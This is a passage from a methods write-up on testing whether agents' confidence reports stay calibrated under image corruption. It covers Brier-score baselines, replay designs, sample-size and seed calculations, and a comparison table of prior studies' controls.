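The agents being compared have to write the same kinds of text. Damani and colleagues found that just asking a model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error somewhat. If only the rewarded agents wrote such an analysis, the apparent effect of the reward would include the effect of the instruction.

Missing confidence values can also mislead testers. Hathidara recorded a confidence of 0.5 whenever an agent failed to write a readable one, and by the end of training in TextWorld the control agent's output was readable only 74% of the time. Under this rule, if an agent always reported 0.9 but omitted the number for a quarter of corrupted images, its average confidence on those images would drop to 0.8, which would look like a sensible response to the corruption. Testers should report how many values are missing and score the stated ones separately.

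Testers also need to confirm that corruption lowers the success rate of both clean-trained agents. Ovadia and colleagues want a model to become less certain as a shift grows, assuming the shift reduces accuracy. Accuracy barely fell in the tests by Cui and colleagues, and it more than doubled for one agent when Xuan and colleagues changed the search engine. An agent that ignores the quality of its observations can look well calibrated in such tests. Harmless corruptions are still useful as a separate test, because they should not lower confidence.

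The agent's Brier score should be compared with the scores of two constant forecasts. One always reports the clean success rate, 0.85, and the other reports the actual success rate for the kind and severity of corruption under test. When success falls to 0.50, the first scores 0.35² + 0.25 = 0.3725 and the second scores 0.25. An agent that scores 0.30 has responded to the corruption, but its forecasts are still worse than the base rate alone. The second constant forecast would have a perfect ECE. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, relies mainly on the Brier score and negative log-likelihood. It uses ECE as a secondary measure, with equal numbers of cases in each bin, which, as Ovadia and colleagues explain, roughly equalizes the estimation error across bins.

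A low average error can hide a failure to respond to corruption, so testers should report how the error changes with severity as well as its level. If we measure severity by the loss of success, the slope of overconfidence is

slope = 1 − (fall in average confidence) / (fall in success rate).

A slope of 0 means that confidence falls exactly as much as success does, and a slope of 1 means that confidence does not change. If success falls from 0.85 to 0.50 while confidence falls from 0.85 to 0.75, the slope is 0.71. Lowering every report by 0.10 would reduce an overconfident agent's error without changing the slope, so a smaller error is not enough by itself. A slope of 0 is not enough either, because an agent that is 0.30 too confident at every severity has that slope. A test should also report the error at each severity, because a straight line can hide a sudden rise in error.

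An agent may rank episodes better because it recognizes hard tasks, even if it can't recognize bad images. A test can separate these explanations by using repeated attempts at the same task. Comparing clean and corrupted attempts at the same step shows whether confidence responds to the corruption. Comparing attempts under the same kind and severity of corruption shows whether the agent can tell that a particular attempt is going wrong. In Hathidara's experiments, all attempts at a task began with the same observation, so first-step confidence could not reflect differences in what the agent saw. With random noise it could, because one attempt may begin with a clearer image than another.

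Calibration measures don't show whether the agent's confidence leads to good decisions, so the experiment also needs stated payoffs. After the third step, the agent either continues or hands over to a person. The payoffs are the same as in the sorting example (1 for success, −4 for failure and 0 for handing over), so the agent should again continue only if its chance of success is above 0.8. Continuing every time earns an average of 0.25 on clean images but −1.5 when the success rate is 0.50. Repeating the calculation with −1 for failure, which lowers the threshold to 0.5, would show whether the result depends on the choice of payoffs.

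Testers should fix the main measure, the pass mark and the rule for choosing a training checkpoint before the main run, and choose checkpoints on clean data only. Choosing them on corrupted data would leak information about the test into training. Hathidara also fixed the main criterion in advance. The present design has eight corruptions at three severities, which makes 24 combinations. If the reward had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 71% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, would divide the 5% threshold by 24.

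### Separating the policy from the confidence reading

Corruption can change both an agent's actions and the confidence it reports, and a live run mixes the two effects. The simulator can store a clean and a corrupted version of every image. A tester can then replay an episode with its recorded actions and change only the images the agent uses to judge its confidence.

If one model writes both the action and the confidence number, the tester supplies the recorded action and lets the model write only the number. The history should omit earlier confidence numbers because they would carry over information from the original run. Damani and colleagues similarly held a model's answer fixed and sampled several analyses of it. The resulting confidences usually varied little, which suggests that a replay could detect fairly small effects. A separate success predictor like the one Francis-Meretzki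 and colleagues train is easier to isolate, but if it uses the policy's internal features, the tester has to rerun the policy on the altered images to get those features.

Hathidara's work is the closest precedent. It scored trained agents on partial recordings of the untrained model's episodes and, separately, scored agents in live episodes, but all the observations were uncorrupted.

Replaying both clean and corrupted episodes gives four combinations. The numbers here are invented.

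| Images used for acting | Images used for confidence | Success rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Clean | corrupted | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Corrupted | clean | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | 0.50 | 0.72 |

In the live corrupted run, the agent's confidence is 0.22 too high. Computing only the confidence from the clean images removes 0.12 of this error, so that part came from misreading the current state. The other 0.10 remains. If the agent's confidence is accurate for a policy that acts on clean images, this remainder comes from assuming that the images will be clean for the rest of the episode.

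Replaying only the clean episodes would be misleading. Corruption lowers confidence by 0.05 in those episodes, which looks like appropriate caution, but raises it by 0.12 in the episodes where the agent acted on corrupted images, because it hides the signs of trouble. Testers also shouldn't score the replayed clean episodes for calibration, because their outcomes followed from actions the agent chose after seeing uncorrupted images.

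A test can feed the same recorded images and actions to two agents trained on clean observations, one with the calibration reward and one without. If their confidence responds differently, the calibration reward has changed the confidence signal itself. A difference that appears only in live runs could come from a change in how the agents act.

### How many episodes and training runs

To test calibration within a confidence bin, a tester has to estimate the success rate there. For a success rate p and a 95% interval of ±0.05, the number of independent episodes is

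n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05².

With p = 0.77, n is 273. With p = 0.50, it is 385.

Steps from one episode don't count as separate samples, because they share an outcome. If every step of a 30-step episode falls in the same bin, 273 steps come from only about nine episodes, and the interval is roughly ±0.27. Repeated attempts at one task are not fully independent either. With six attempts per task and a correlation of 0.3 between their outcomes, the required number of episodes rises by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, from 273 to 683. The main calibration test should therefore use a different task for every episode, with repeated attempts kept in a separate set.

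At 273 episodes per bin, the number needed for p = 0.77, five equally filled bins need 1,365 episodes. Filling them separately for clean images and all 24 corrupted combinations would take 34,125 episodes per agent. A smaller plan runs 350 episodes for each corrupted combination, enough to estimate its overall success rate to about ±0.05. Pooling the four new corruptions at one severity gives 1,400 episodes, or 280 per bin. Adding 1,400 clean episodes brings the total to 9,800 per agent. Testers should still report average overconfidence for each corruption, because opposite errors can cancel in the pooled bins.

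The within-task test needs tasks on which both agents sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Of Hathidara's 128 tasks, only 7 to 13 met this requirement for any pair of agents. At that rate, finding 100 usable tasks would require about 1,000 to 1,800 in total. Using a pilot to select tasks of medium difficulty could reduce that number.

More episodes make the estimate for one trained agent more precise, but they can't show whether training again from a different random seed would give the same result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from a single seed an anecdote. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of runs affects the chance of a false or missed finding. Under the usual normal approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two training methods requires

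n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (σ/d)²

runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If calibration error varies by 0.04 between runs and the difference worth detecting is 0.05, each agent needs 11 runs.

There are conflicting recommendations for estimating uncertainty from a small number of runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately for each task, but finds these intervals too narrow with three runs. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, concludes that bootstrap intervals are untrustworthy with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment. That analysis compared algorithms across a set of environments, so the 100-run threshold may not apply to fine-tuned vision-language models. Publishing the result of every run would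 at least let others see the variation.

The compute required makes 100 runs of each agent unlikely. Each of Cui and colleagues' training runs took about nine hours on eight GPUs, or 72 GPU-hours. At that rate, 11 runs of each of the four agents would take 3,168 GPU-hours, slightly more than the 2,880 their whole project used, and 100 runs of each would take 28,800. Training on long episodes would probably take more compute than their training on single questions. If compute is limited, most runs should go to the two clean-trained agents.

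### Controls in the main studies

The table checks the main studies against these controls. "With and without calibration" includes corrections made after training as well as calibration rewards. A dash means that the control does not apply. None of the studies replayed episodes while corrupting only the inputs to the confidence reading.

| Study | With and without calibration | Clean training, corrupted test | Graded severity | Clear fall in success | Constant forecast | Within-task comparison | Stated payoffs |
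|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues (classifiers) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | — | no |
| Malik and colleagues (model-based agents) | yes | no | no | — | no | no | yes |
| Charpentier and colleagues (control tasks) | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Damani and colleagues (question answering) | yes | no, evidence also missing in training | no | — | no | — | no |
| Xuan and colleagues (search agents) | yes | new search engine only | no | no, success rose | no | — | no |
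| Hathidara (text environments) | yes | no | no | — | yes | yes | no |
| Cui and colleagues (degraded images) | yes | not stated | yes | no, below 0.03 | no | no | no |
| Ferdous (degraded images) | yes, temperature scaling | yes | yes | yes, in severe low light | no | — | no |
| Huang and colleagues (robot policies) | no | no, refitted after the shift | by type of change | yes | in ordinary scenes | no | no |
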